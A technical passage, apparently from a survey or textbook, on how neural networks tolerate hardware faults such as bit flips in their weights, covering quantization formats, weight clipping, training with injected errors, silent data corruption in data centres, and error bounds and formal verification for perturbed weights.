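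Attackers can also cause faults. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, list lasers, voltage glitches and Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some rows of memory makes neighbouring rows lose charge.

Many machines protect their memory with error-correcting codes. A common type corrects one wrong bit in each word of memory and detects two. This works well against rare particle strikes, but when 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors, more than the code can correct. The codes also don't protect against faults in the arithmetic circuits.

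### How far one flipped bit can move a weight

Most training software stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m between 0 and 1:

weight = ± (1 + m) · 2^(e − 127).

For 0.5, m is 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 128 to e, which gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do far less:

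| Format | Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point (five exponent bits) | Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |
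| 8-bit integer, range −1 to 1 | Highest bit | about −0.5 |

The last row uses quantization, which stores each weight as a whole number of equal steps. Flipping bit k of an 8-bit integer, with k from 0 to 7, changes it by 2^k steps, so a single flip changes the weight by at most 128 steps, or about 1 if the range is −1 to 1.

In 32-bit floating point, the top exponent bit is 0 for every weight with magnitude below 2, so flipping it makes the weight enormous, infinite or invalid. For a weight with magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. Both cases occur in the toy network, where class A scores 0.7 + 4v and class B scores u. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.7 raises A's score to 2.4 × 10³⁸, so the network labels every input A. The same flip turns the 4 into about 10⁻³⁸, which is effectively a stuck-at-zero fault, and labels change only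 for inputs with x₁ + x₂ − x₃ above 0.967. A test on the grey input alone would miss both faults, because its label stays A.

### Why bounds for small changes fail

At the grey input, u is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. The weight w that multiplies u in B's score is 1. The label stays A as long as w rises by less than 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This limit is like a certified radius, but for a weight instead of an input. Of the 32 possible single-bit flips in w, 30 leave the label unchanged because they either lower w or raise it by less than 0.4. The other two change the label. Flipping the highest bit of the fraction raises w to 1.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent makes it infinite.

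In larger networks, a bound proportional to the weight change still holds after a flip of this kind, but it guarantees nothing useful if it only limits the change in the scores to 10³⁸. Estimates based on the slope or curvature of the loss at the current weights can be wrong, because they describe only a small neighbourhood of those weights. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested HERO, a training method with guarantees against small, bounded weight changes. After ordinary training, 48.3% of the 21,840 parameters in an MNIST network had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than 10%, compared with 47.0% after training with HERO.

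### Measuring tolerance by fault injection

Real faults are too rare to wait for, so researchers create artificial ones and observe the result. In a typical experiment, they

1. run the network without faults and record its outputs,
2. choose a type of fault, a place and a time, usually at random,
3. alter the value there and run the same inputs again,
4. compare the outputs, then repeat with another fault.

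The fault rate p is often the probability that any given bit is wrong. A network with W weights of b bits each then has pbW wrong bits on average. For 5.5 million 8-bit weights and p = 1%, that is 440,000 wrong bits.

The alteration can occur at several levels. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes faults in weights and activations, in graphics processor (GPU) instructions, and in the chip's registers and other components. Simulating the hardware in more detail makes the faults more realistic but takes much more computation. Tung and colleagues simulated individual logic gates, which took over three million hours of simulator time.

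The outcome categories come from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A fault is benign if it doesn't affect the output. The hardware may correct a fault, or detect it without being able to correct it. If the output is wrong and the hardware gives no warning, the result is silent data corruption.

Studies define wrong outputs differently. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* counts any change to a token (a word or word fragment) in a language model's answer. Studies of image classifiers often use the relative accuracy drop, the loss of accuracy divided by the accuracy without faults. If a fault changes the wording of a language model's answer but the answer is still right, the first definition counts an error even though accuracy is unchanged.

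### One flip in a 32-bit network

In the best-known study of single bit flips, *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused a relative accuracy drop above 10%. For eight MNIST networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time. Testing VGG16 on ImageNet this way would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters.

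Between 40% and 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, depending on the network. Every network had at least one parameter where a single bit flip cut accuracy by more than 90%. Doubling the width of the layers left the share of vulnerable parameters at about 50%.

Most of the vulnerable shares are close to one half because of ReLU. A flip that makes a positive weight enormous produces an activation that outweighs the others, but if the weight is negative, the result is a large negative number, which ReLU replaces with zero. When Hong and colleagues used a variant of ReLU that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. In the five networks where they compared flips from 0 to 1 with flips from 1 to 0, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage.

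The share of vulnerable parameters is a worst-case figure, because a parameter counts even if only one of its 32 bits is dangerous. In VGG16, 42.1% of the parameters were vulnerable, but if only the top exponent bit of each is dangerous, a random bit flip is harmful about 1.3% of the time. A tester who tried 50 random flips would see no serious damage about half the time, and would need about 230 flips for a 95% chance of seeing any.

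### Choosing a safer number format

Hong and colleagues also converted every parameter of an MNIST network to an 8-bit integer. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49.0% to zero, and accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 99.03%.

That result concerns one flip at a time. Stutz and colleagues flipped many bits at once in a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, and found that details of the weight format strongly affected test error. The table gives the average test error over 50 random patterns of flips. Each row adds one change to the row above.

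| Format | No flips | 0.05% of bits | 0.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| Separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range from smallest to largest weight | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest step | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

The largest gain comes from giving each layer its own range. If one layer has weights up to 1 and another only up to 0.1, a shared range lets a flip move a weight in the second layer by 1, ten times that layer's largest weight. A separate range limits the change to 0.1.

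The third row fits the range more closely but increases the error, because the range is no longer centred on zero and the sign bit no longer matches the sign of the weight. Unsigned integers avoid this problem because they have no sign bit. The last change, from truncation to rounding, hardly affects the error without flips, since training can compensate for truncation, but it lowers the error at a 0.5% flip rate from 17.00% to 11.28%.

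### Weight clipping

Weight clipping forces every weight to stay within a small range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, throughout training. The benefit does not come simply from making the weights smaller. The quantization range shrinks with them, so a flip does just as much damage relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues give a different explanation:

1. The training loss rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the scores.
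2. With small weights, the network can produce large differences only by adding up the contributions of many weights.
3. Each weight then matters less, so a flip in one of them does less damage.

Suppose ten weights of 1, each multiplied by an activation of 1, add up to a score of 10. Flipping the top bit of one of these 8-bit weights reduces it to about zero and lowers the score by about a tenth. If each top bit flips with probability 1%, the chance of losing at least that much is 9.6%. If weights are limited to 0.1, reaching the same score takes a hundred of them. Losing a tenth of the score then takes ten flips, which has a probability below one in ten million.

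To test this explanation, the researchers changed the training target so that the network no longer had to be fully confident. With weights clipped at 0.15 and 1% of bits wrong, this raised the error from 13.08% to 29.40%, as the explanation predicts. *MCEL* (2026) builds on this link between margins and tolerance by using a margin-based loss to train quantized networks.

### Training with injected errors

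The third step is to train the network on faults like those it will meet. For each batch of images, Stutz and colleagues

1. clip the weights and convert them to integers,
2. compute the gradient of the loss with these weights,
3. flip each bit with probability p and compute the gradient again,
4. add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original floating-point weights.

They begin injecting errors only after the ordinary loss has fallen below a threshold, because errors at the very start can stop training from converging. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, later gave each layer its own clipping limit. The test errors on CIFAR-10 were:

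| Method | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits | 1.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best format from the previous table | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With weights clipped at 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With clipping and injected errors | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| With a clipping limit for each layer and injected errors | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement at 1%, and injected errors matter more as the fault rate rises.

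The injected bit errors must change from batch to batch. A network trained on one fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits had an error of 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random ones. This resembles the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained with FGSM. Networks trained on random patterns also tolerated faults measured on real chips. On a chip whose faults clustered in columns, with about 1.08% of bits wrong, the error was 7.34%.

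Tolerance of bit flips in the weights did not carry over to flips in the inputs or activations. The best network in the table had an error rate of 22.40% when 0.5% of the bits in the input image were flipped, and 19.83% when 0.5% of the bits in the activations were flipped. Injecting flips into the weights, inputs and activations during training lowered these rates to 13.80% and 13.51%, but raised the error rate without flips to 9.16%.

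### Limiting the activations

Another defence leaves the weights unchanged but limits the error that a corrupted weight can pass to later layers. ReLU6, for example, is a version of ReLU that replaces any value above 6 with 6. If a bit flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ and the activation it multiplies is 1, ReLU outputs 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas ReLU6 outputs 6. The ReLU6 output is still wrong, but later layers can often tolerate an error of this size.

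Hong and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ReLU6 and found a vulnerable share of 1.4%, compared with 50.2% with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 in an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet reduced the vulnerable share from 47.3% to 2.8%, but it also reduced accuracy without faults from 56.5% to 39.8%, because many normal activations were above 6. Setting each layer's limit to the largest activation seen on clean images kept accuracy at 56.5% and reduced the vulnerable share to 5.3%. These limits do not protect the final layer, which has no ReLU.

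### Random and targeted faults

Random faults correspond to random noise, and targeted faults, which an attacker chooses to do the most damage, correspond to adversarial perturbations. A 2021 paper by Stutz and colleagues measured the difference between the effects of the two kinds of fault. They limited the attacker to a fixed number of bit flips, with at most one per weight, and reported the highest error over 80 attempts. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives an error of 90%.

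| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best format only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| With weights clipped at 0.05 | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random errors | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 80.36% |
| With clipping and chosen errors | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 77.43% |

The network has 44 million bits. With the best format alone, 160 chosen flips made it useless, while 44,000 random ones (0.1% of the bits) raised its error only to 5.54%. Random flips are therefore a poor test of worst-case fault tolerance, just as noise is a poor test of robustness to attack.

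As with input attacks, a weak search for the worst case makes a network look more robust than it is. For the clipped network with 320 flips, an earlier search method found an error of only 24.96%, while a stronger method found 60.76%.

Training on random bit errors helped against errors chosen by an attacker, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images gave almost no protection against FGSM. Stutz and colleagues point to the difference in scale, since training at a 2% error rate flips about 880,000 random bits at once, including 110,000 of the most significant bits, while the attacker can flip at most 640. The benefit varied between data sets. On Tiny ImageNet, which is harder and has more classes, 160 chosen flips still caused an error of 76.74% after training on random errors and 61.06% after training on chosen ones.

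### Flatter loss and mixed formats

Pranto and colleagues tried to make 32-bit networks more tolerant of faults by changing only the training. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The whole matrix takes too long to compute, so they estimate its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If H is the Hessian and v is a list of random signs (+1 or −1), then vᵀHv equals the trace on average. They add this estimate to the loss whenever the curvature is high, which pushes training towards flatter regions.

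The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 46.6% to 34.6% in an MNIST network and from 40.1% to 33.6% in a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The number of chosen bit flips needed to reduce an ImageNet ResNet50 to 0.1% accuracy rose from 11 to 29. Training took about ten times as long on CIFAR-10, but restricting the calculation to the last few layers cut the extra time to 18% for large networks.

Even with these gains, about a third of the parameters remain vulnerable, whereas 8-bit storage left no vulnerable parameters in Hong and colleagues' MNIST network. It is also unclear why flatness helps when a fault changes a weight to 10³⁸, which is far outside any region the Hessian describes.

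Common quantization software quantizes the weights but keeps a few other parameters in more precise formats, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026). In image classifiers, these are mainly the constants b added in each layer, which are stored as 32-bit integers. One bit flip can change such an integer by up to 2³¹ steps, compared with up to 128 for an 8-bit weight.

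In a quantized ResNet18, a random bit flip in one of these high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the classifiers tested, so in the most favourable case only one random flip in 500 hits a high-precision parameter. Stutz and colleagues avoided this weakness by quantizing every parameter, including the constants.

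The gap matters most in the worst case. Flips confined to high-precision parameters reduced six classifiers and four language models to guessing in between 81.5% and 100% of runs. The median number of flips in those runs was at most 24. Limiting the activations did not help the classifiers, because 8-bit arithmetic already caps activations at nearly the same values. Protecting these parameters with stronger error correction should require little extra memory, since they take up so few bits.

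### Faults in language models

In a language model, the damage also depends on when the fault occurs. The model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, then uses them to generate one token at a time. Huang and colleagues built a tool that injects a fault at a chosen stage, and tested three models on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. They always took the most probable next token, so any difference from the fault-free answer must have come from the fault.

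Faults did more damage while the model was processing the prompt or producing its first token than later. Every later token depends on the stored results and on the tokens already generated, so an early error can affect the whole answer. Errors grew in layers that reduce the number of activations and shrank in layers that increase it. In 16-bit floating point, certain exponent bits caused the worst corruption. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing.

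A running system can also check itself for faults. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) regularly runs a language model on a fixed test input and compares the values in its last layer with a stored copy. This detected more than 94% of single bit flips and added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time. BARE-AI instead uses extra circuits on the chip to monitor statistics of the activations, such as the share that are zero. Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracies of up to 98% for image models and between 74% and 95% for language models, with about 10% more delay. Both checks allow the machine to repair weights before the faults do more damage, but neither makes the network itself more tolerant of faults.

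### Faults in data centres

Large training runs use so many chips that silent errors are common, even though they are rare on any one chip. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that silent errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and that Meta recorded six incidents in a 54-day run. That run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in total, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Six incidents amount to about one for every 400 years of GPU time. The true rate may be higher, because this count excludes errors that went unnoticed.

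The average also hides differences between machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites an analysis in which about one in 1,000 of Meta's machines had silent data corruption. If the cause is a permanent defect, an affected machine may make the same error repeatedly while the others make none.

Tung and colleagues examined what such defects do to the numbers a GPU produces. They injected stuck-at faults into a detailed model of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and multiplications of the kind networks use. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 in a detected error or a program that failed to finish. Among 600 million corrupted values:

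| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Wrong but valid number | 48.3% |
| Infinite or invalid | 1.0% |

Zeros are common because a fault in the control circuits can stop a calculation, leaving the output memory at its initial value of zero. Such a fault often corrupts 20% to 75% of one GPU processing block's output.

These faults differ from those in the usual injection experiments, which flip single bits at random positions. Fewer than 40% of the wrong but valid numbers had only one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. Experiments with single random flips may therefore exaggerate the danger of enormous weights while missing faults that set many values to zero at once. The random-flip model remains reasonable for low-voltage memory, where Stutz and colleagues checked it against real chips, but it poorly represents defects in a GPU's logic.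 Software that checks only for infinite or invalid numbers would miss 99% of the corrupted values, although it could still catch a fault that produces many wrong values if at least one is infinite.

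## Bounds when weights, neurons and inputs are disturbed together

A GPU fault that sets many values to zero can have the same effect as several neurons failing at once. Nobody can test every combination of failures. A chip with 150 neurons that may lose any 50 of them has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of failures, and each would need a test on every input. A bound calculated from the weights avoids these tests. Similar layer-by-layer reasoning gives a bound when the input and weights change at the same time.

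### Crashed neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, bound the effect of crashed neurons, whose outputs are stuck at zero, in a network with M hidden layers and one output. The bound depends on:

- f_l, the number of crashed neurons in layer l,
- N_l, the number of neurons in layer l,
- w_l, the largest absolute weight entering layer l, with w_{M+1} for the weights entering the output,
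- K, the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function σ, which is its steepest slope,
- C, the largest error that one failed neuron can make in its own output.

Crashes in layer l change the network's output by at most

C · f_l · [K(N_{l+1} − f_{l+1})w_{l+1}] × … × [K(N_M − f_M)w_M] · w_{M+1}.

Adding these amounts over all layers gives the full bound. Each square bracket stands for one later layer, so the number of brackets depends on the depth of the crash. The count excludes crashed neurons in later layers because they pass nothing on.

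Take two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, so that C = 1 and K = 0.25. The second layer has 50 neurons. The largest weights are 0.05 into the second layer and 0.02 out of it. If one neuron in the first layer crashes:

1. Its output falls from at most 1 to 0, so the input to each second-layer neuron changes by at most 0.05.
2. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.25, so the output of each second-layer neuron changes by at most 0.0125.
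3. The network's output adds up 50 of these errors, each with a weight of at most 0.02. The total is at most 50 × 0.02 × 0.0125 = 0.0125.

A crash in the second layer reaches the output directly and changes it by at most 0.02. A first-layer crash has a smaller bound here because its one bracket is 0.25 × 50 × 0.05 = 0.625, which is less than 1. If the weights into the second layer could reach 0.1, the bracket would be 1.25 and a first-layer crash could change the output by up to 0.025, more than a second-layer crash.

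How much added error a network can tolerate depends on its accuracy without faults. Suppose its output must stay within ε of the correct value, and without faults it stays within ε′. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the network tolerates any set of crashes for which the error bound is below ε − ε′. With ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.03, that limit is 0.07. The bound is 0.0625 for five crashes in the first layer and 0.06 for three in the second, so the network tolerates either. If the network only just meets its accuracy requirement, ε − ε′ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee that it tolerates any crashes.

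Extra neurons can increase the number of neuron crashes a network tolerates. In a network with one hidden layer, the limit is (ε − ε′)/w₂. Replacing every neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, doubles this limit without changing the output. Weight clipping, described in the previous section, also spreads the computation over more weights.

For a two-class classifier, the output can be the difference between the two scores. The label then cannot change as long as the bound is below the margin.

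### Neurons that send arbitrary values

A crashed sigmoid neuron has an error of at most 1, but a Byzantine neuron, which sends arbitrary values, can have a much larger one. If nothing limits these values, a single Byzantine neuron with a non-zero weight into the output can change the output to any value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui conclude that no network can then tolerate even one. A bit flip that raises a ReLU neuron's output to 10³⁸ comes close to this unbounded case.

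If the values a neuron can send are limited, the same bound applies with a larger C. With ReLU6, for example, C is 6, so an arbitrary value from one second-layer neuron changes the output by at most 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, compared with 0.02 for a crashed sigmoid neuron. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest absolute value that a faulty neuron can send. This C is slightly too small if the value can be negative, because a neuron that should send 1 but sends −C is wrong by C + 1.

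A single faulty weight usually does less damage than a failed neuron because it affects only one connection. If a weight of 0.05 into the second layer is stuck at zero, the receiving neuron's output changes by at most 0.0125 and the network's output by at most 0.00025, which is one eightieth of the bound for losing the whole neuron.

The same reasoning covers low-precision arithmetic, where rounding causes a small error in every neuron's output. If the first layer of the example has 200 neurons and rounding changes each neuron's output by up to 0.01, errors from the second layer add at most 0.01 to the output, and errors from the first layer add at most 0.025.

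### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound is close to exact only if the crashed neurons have the largest weights and outputs near 1, their errors all change the output in the same direction, and every later neuron is where its slope is steepest. When many neurons crash, the bound can exceed the largest possible change in the output. In the two-layer example, 100 crashes among the 200 first-layer neurons give a bound of 1.25, although the output can never change by more than 50 × 0.02 = 1.

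El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, measured the actual errors in random networks with four layers of four neurons. For each input, they found the set of crashes that caused the largest error, then compared the maximum of these errors over all inputs with their average. In ReLU networks, the maximum was typically about 100 times the average, so a guarantee for every input has to allow for a much larger error than crashes cause on a typical input. In sigmoid networks, the two were close, because a sigmoid neuron far from its steep region barely responds to a change in its input.

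The error in the ReLU networks also depended on K as it does in the formula. It grew as a power of K, and crashes in earlier layers did more damage than crashes in later layers when K was above 1 and less when K was below 1.

El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the largest weights in the formula with the average absolute weights to get a less pessimistic estimate. They tested it on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, crashing every possible set of up to five neurons. This took about 10¹¹ runs of the network and two months of computing. The measured errors stayed below the estimate. Networks trained with dropout had smaller errors, which were further below the estimate.

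The researchers also used the estimate to predict that the network trained without dropout could not tolerate three crashes and keep its average error below 0.15. An upper bound cannot establish this, because the true error may be below 0.15 even when the bound is above it.

With more than one hidden layer, the average version is not a reliable upper bound, although El Mhamdi and colleagues state it as a theorem. Suppose one of 50 second-layer ReLU neurons has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other 49 have weights of 0. The average weight is then 0.02 both into and out of the layer. If every first-layer neuron outputs 1, the crash of any one of them changes the network's output by 1, but the formula gives 0.02 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.02. This is too low because multiplying the layers' averages ignores that the large incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron.

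### An input error and a weight error together

The effect of a joint perturbation can be larger than the sum of the separate effects of its input error and its weight error. Take a chain of three layers with one neuron each and weights 2, 3 and 4. An input of 1 gives an output of 24. If the input and the second weight both rise by 0.1, the output becomes 1.1 × 2 × 3.1 × 4 = 27.28. The increase of 3.28 has three parts:

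| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Input error | 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 4 | 2.40 |
| Weight error | 2 × 0.1 × 4 | 0.80 |
| Both errors multiplied | 0.1 × 2 × 0.1 × 4 | 0.08 |

The last weight, 4, amplifies all three parts.

*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) extends this calculation to full layers. For example, in a four-layer ReLU network, each input pixel may change by up to ε_x and each second-layer weight by up to ε_w. For a weight matrix W, ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron.

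1. In the first layer, the input error moves each neuron by at most ε_x‖W₁‖∞. ReLU cannot make this larger.
2. In the second layer, the weight error acts on the clean activations h₁. It moves each neuron by at most ε_w‖h₁‖₁, where ‖h₁‖₁ is the sum of those activations.
3. The input error also passes through the second layer, but through the altered weights. If each neuron has d incoming weights, their absolute sum can rise to ‖W₂‖∞ + dε_w. This adds at most ε_x‖W₁‖∞(‖W₂‖∞ + dε_w).
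4. The third layer multiplies the total by at most ‖W₃‖∞.
5. The gap between the scores of two classes then changes by at most ‖a − b‖₁ times the result, where a and b are the two classes' weights in the last layer.

The gap between the scores therefore changes by at most

‖a − b‖₁ · ‖W₃‖∞ · [ε_w‖h₁‖₁ + ε_x‖W₁‖∞‖W₂‖∞ + ε_xε_w · d‖W₁‖∞].

The first term in the brackets comes from the weight error, the second from the input error, and the third from the product of the two. The label cannot change as long as this bound is below the gap between the predicted class and every other class.

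The third term is not always negligible. Suppose the second-layer neuron with the largest sum has 128 incoming weights with an average magnitude of 0.05. Then ‖W₂‖∞ is 6.4, and weight errors of ε_w = 0.01 can add as much as 1.28 to it, so the third term is 20% of the second. If the weights change in every layer, each layer contributes such a factor, and three factors of 1.2 increase the effect of the input error by 73%. Setting ε_x to zero leaves a bound for weight errors alone, a case Tsai and colleagues study in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021).

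The toy network from the first section shows why separate tests can miss a joint perturbation. At the grey input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), class A scores 0.7 and class B scores 0.5. If every pixel and every first-layer weight changes by up to 0.05, class A's score stays at 0.7 because neuron v remains off.

| What changes | Highest possible score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.575 | A |
| Pixels only | 0.65 | A |
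| Both | 0.7275 | B |

For an error in the first-layer weights, each neuron's change is at most ε_w‖x‖₁ + ε_x(‖W₁‖∞ + dε_w). In this example, the bound is 0.075 + 0.05 × 3.15 = 0.2325, close to the true maximum of 0.2275. But the last step multiplies the bound by ‖a − b‖₁ = 5, giving 1.16. Most of this comes from neuron v, which has a weight of 4 in A's score but cannot contribute while it is off.

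The bound is therefore correct but about five times too large. It guarantees that the label will not change only when both limits are below 0.0088, but the label stays the same for limits up to 0.044.

### When a weight change acts like an input change

In the first layer, the link between the two kinds of error is exact. Changing the input from x to x + δ gives W₁(x + δ), and changing the weights by ΔW gives (W₁ + ΔW)x. These are equal when

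W₁δ = ΔWx.

The rest of the network then receives the same values and produces the same output.

For a single non-zero input and a fully connected layer, some weight change can always reproduce a given input change. The smallest one is

ΔW = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²,

and its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖W₁δ‖₂/‖x‖₂. *The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022) uses the same relation to study how well networks handle new data. In the toy network, the FGSM perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) raises x₁ + x₂ − x₃ from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding 0.2 to every first-layer weight has exactly the same effect at the grey input, since 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

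In the opposite direction, a given weight change may have no matching δ. The equation always has a solution if the rows of W₁ are linearly independent, but they cannot be when the first layer has more neurons than the input has values. In the toy network, both rows are (1, 1, −1), so any input change shifts both neurons equally before ReLU. Suppose a fault doubles only the weight from x₁ to u. At the grey input, u rises to 1 and v stays at 0, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 1. No input can produce these scores in the fault-free network, because whenever u is 1 there, v is 0.1 and A scores 1.1.

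When a matching δ exists, it can be very large or lie outside the valid pixel range. But if it is shorter than the certified radius at x, the weight change cannot alter the label of x.

The equivalent input perturbation generally differs from one input to the next because ΔWx depends on x. Adding 0.2 to every weight does not change the toy network's output for a black image, whose pixels are all 0, but the FGSM perturbation still raises x₁ + x₂ − x₃ by 0.3.

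An attacker on the input can choose a different δ for every image, and a single ΔW usually cannot reproduce all these choices. If one image is the sum of two others, ΔW's effect on it must be the sum of its effects on those two, but the attacker's perturbations don't have to obey this rule. Evans and Tanner (2026) give the general condition in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. If the columns of X are the images and the columns of D are the perturbations, ΔWX = W₁D has an exact solution only if every row of W₁D is a linear combination of the rows of X. Otherwise, their formula gives only the closest fit. With 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, most sets of perturbations have no exact match.

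Changes to the constants b₁ are an exception, because adding the same δ to every image is exactly equivalent to adding W₁δ to b₁, however many images there are. Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions, so even for one image there may be no weight change that matches a given δ. In later layers, a weight change can match a change in the activations, but there may be no input that produces those activations.

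Evans and Tanner also give a guarantee that covers weight changes in any number of layers at once. It has the same form as the certified radius for inputs. If L_θ is the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights, the label cannot change while the ℓ₂ norm of the weight change is below margin/(√2·L_θ).

Evans and Tanner tested this on one image and a ResNet18 that they had trained to misclassify certain images after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The margin was 2.55 and L_θ was about 564, so the formula gives a radius of 0.0032. The label first changed at 17% pruning, where the norm of the weight change was 0.0914, about 29 times the radius. They call this radius provable, but they estimated L_θ from the slope at the original weights. As with inputs, that slope can be smaller than the true constant, which would make the radius too large.

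### Formal verification with wrong weights

Verification software can give tighter guarantees than these formulas because it tracks the set of values each layer can produce. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues) applies this approach to weight errors. It represents the possible values as a central point plus a combination of directions, with linear limits on how far the values can move along them. Uncertain weights add directions to this set. One direction can also affect several weights, such as a whole row, and VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* recommends this for modelling different patterns of hardware errors.

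In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built the method into a general verification tool that can handle uncertain inputs and weights together. They tested weight changes on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 1024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons, or about 1.6 million weights. They let every weight in the fourth layer change by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range and proved the label safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 images may still be safe, because the method overestimates the set of possible outputs.

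A change of 0.2% is about the rounding error of an 8-bit format. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by half the range, which is 250 times as much. Tumlin and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time, and they note that wide layers or errors in several layers greatly increase the computing time.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, deal with actual bit flips. Their tool, BFAVerifier, checks whether flipping up to a given number of bits in any single parameter can change the label, for one input or a small region of inputs. For each parameter, it

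1. works out which values the flips can produce and encloses them in intervals,
2. calculates a range for every neuron that covers all these values and all allowed inputs,
3. splits the intervals and tries again if the ranges are too wide to prove the label safe,
4. passes any parameter that is still undecided to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds a harmful flip.

The following results cover every parameter in each network, with one, two or four flips allowed and a limit of one hour per task. The aircraft networks recommend manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and the tool checked a safety property that held when there were no faults.

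| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flips found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| Aircraft, 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons | about 13,300 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

A network can be vulnerable on individual inputs even if no single bit flip lowers its overall accuracy much. Hong and colleagues found no parameter in their 8-bit MNIST network for which a single flip lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested six smaller 8-bit networks and, for 69 of 120 images, found a single flip that changed that image's label. The two results are compatible because a flip that changes one image's label may leave nearly all other labels unchanged.

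Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of up to 200 parameters per layer in networks with up to 6.06 million parameters. Across all their MNIST networks, they proved about 99% of the sampled parameters safe against one flip when the input was fixed. They did not establish whether the parameters outside the sample were safe, and an attacker needs only one harmful parameter.

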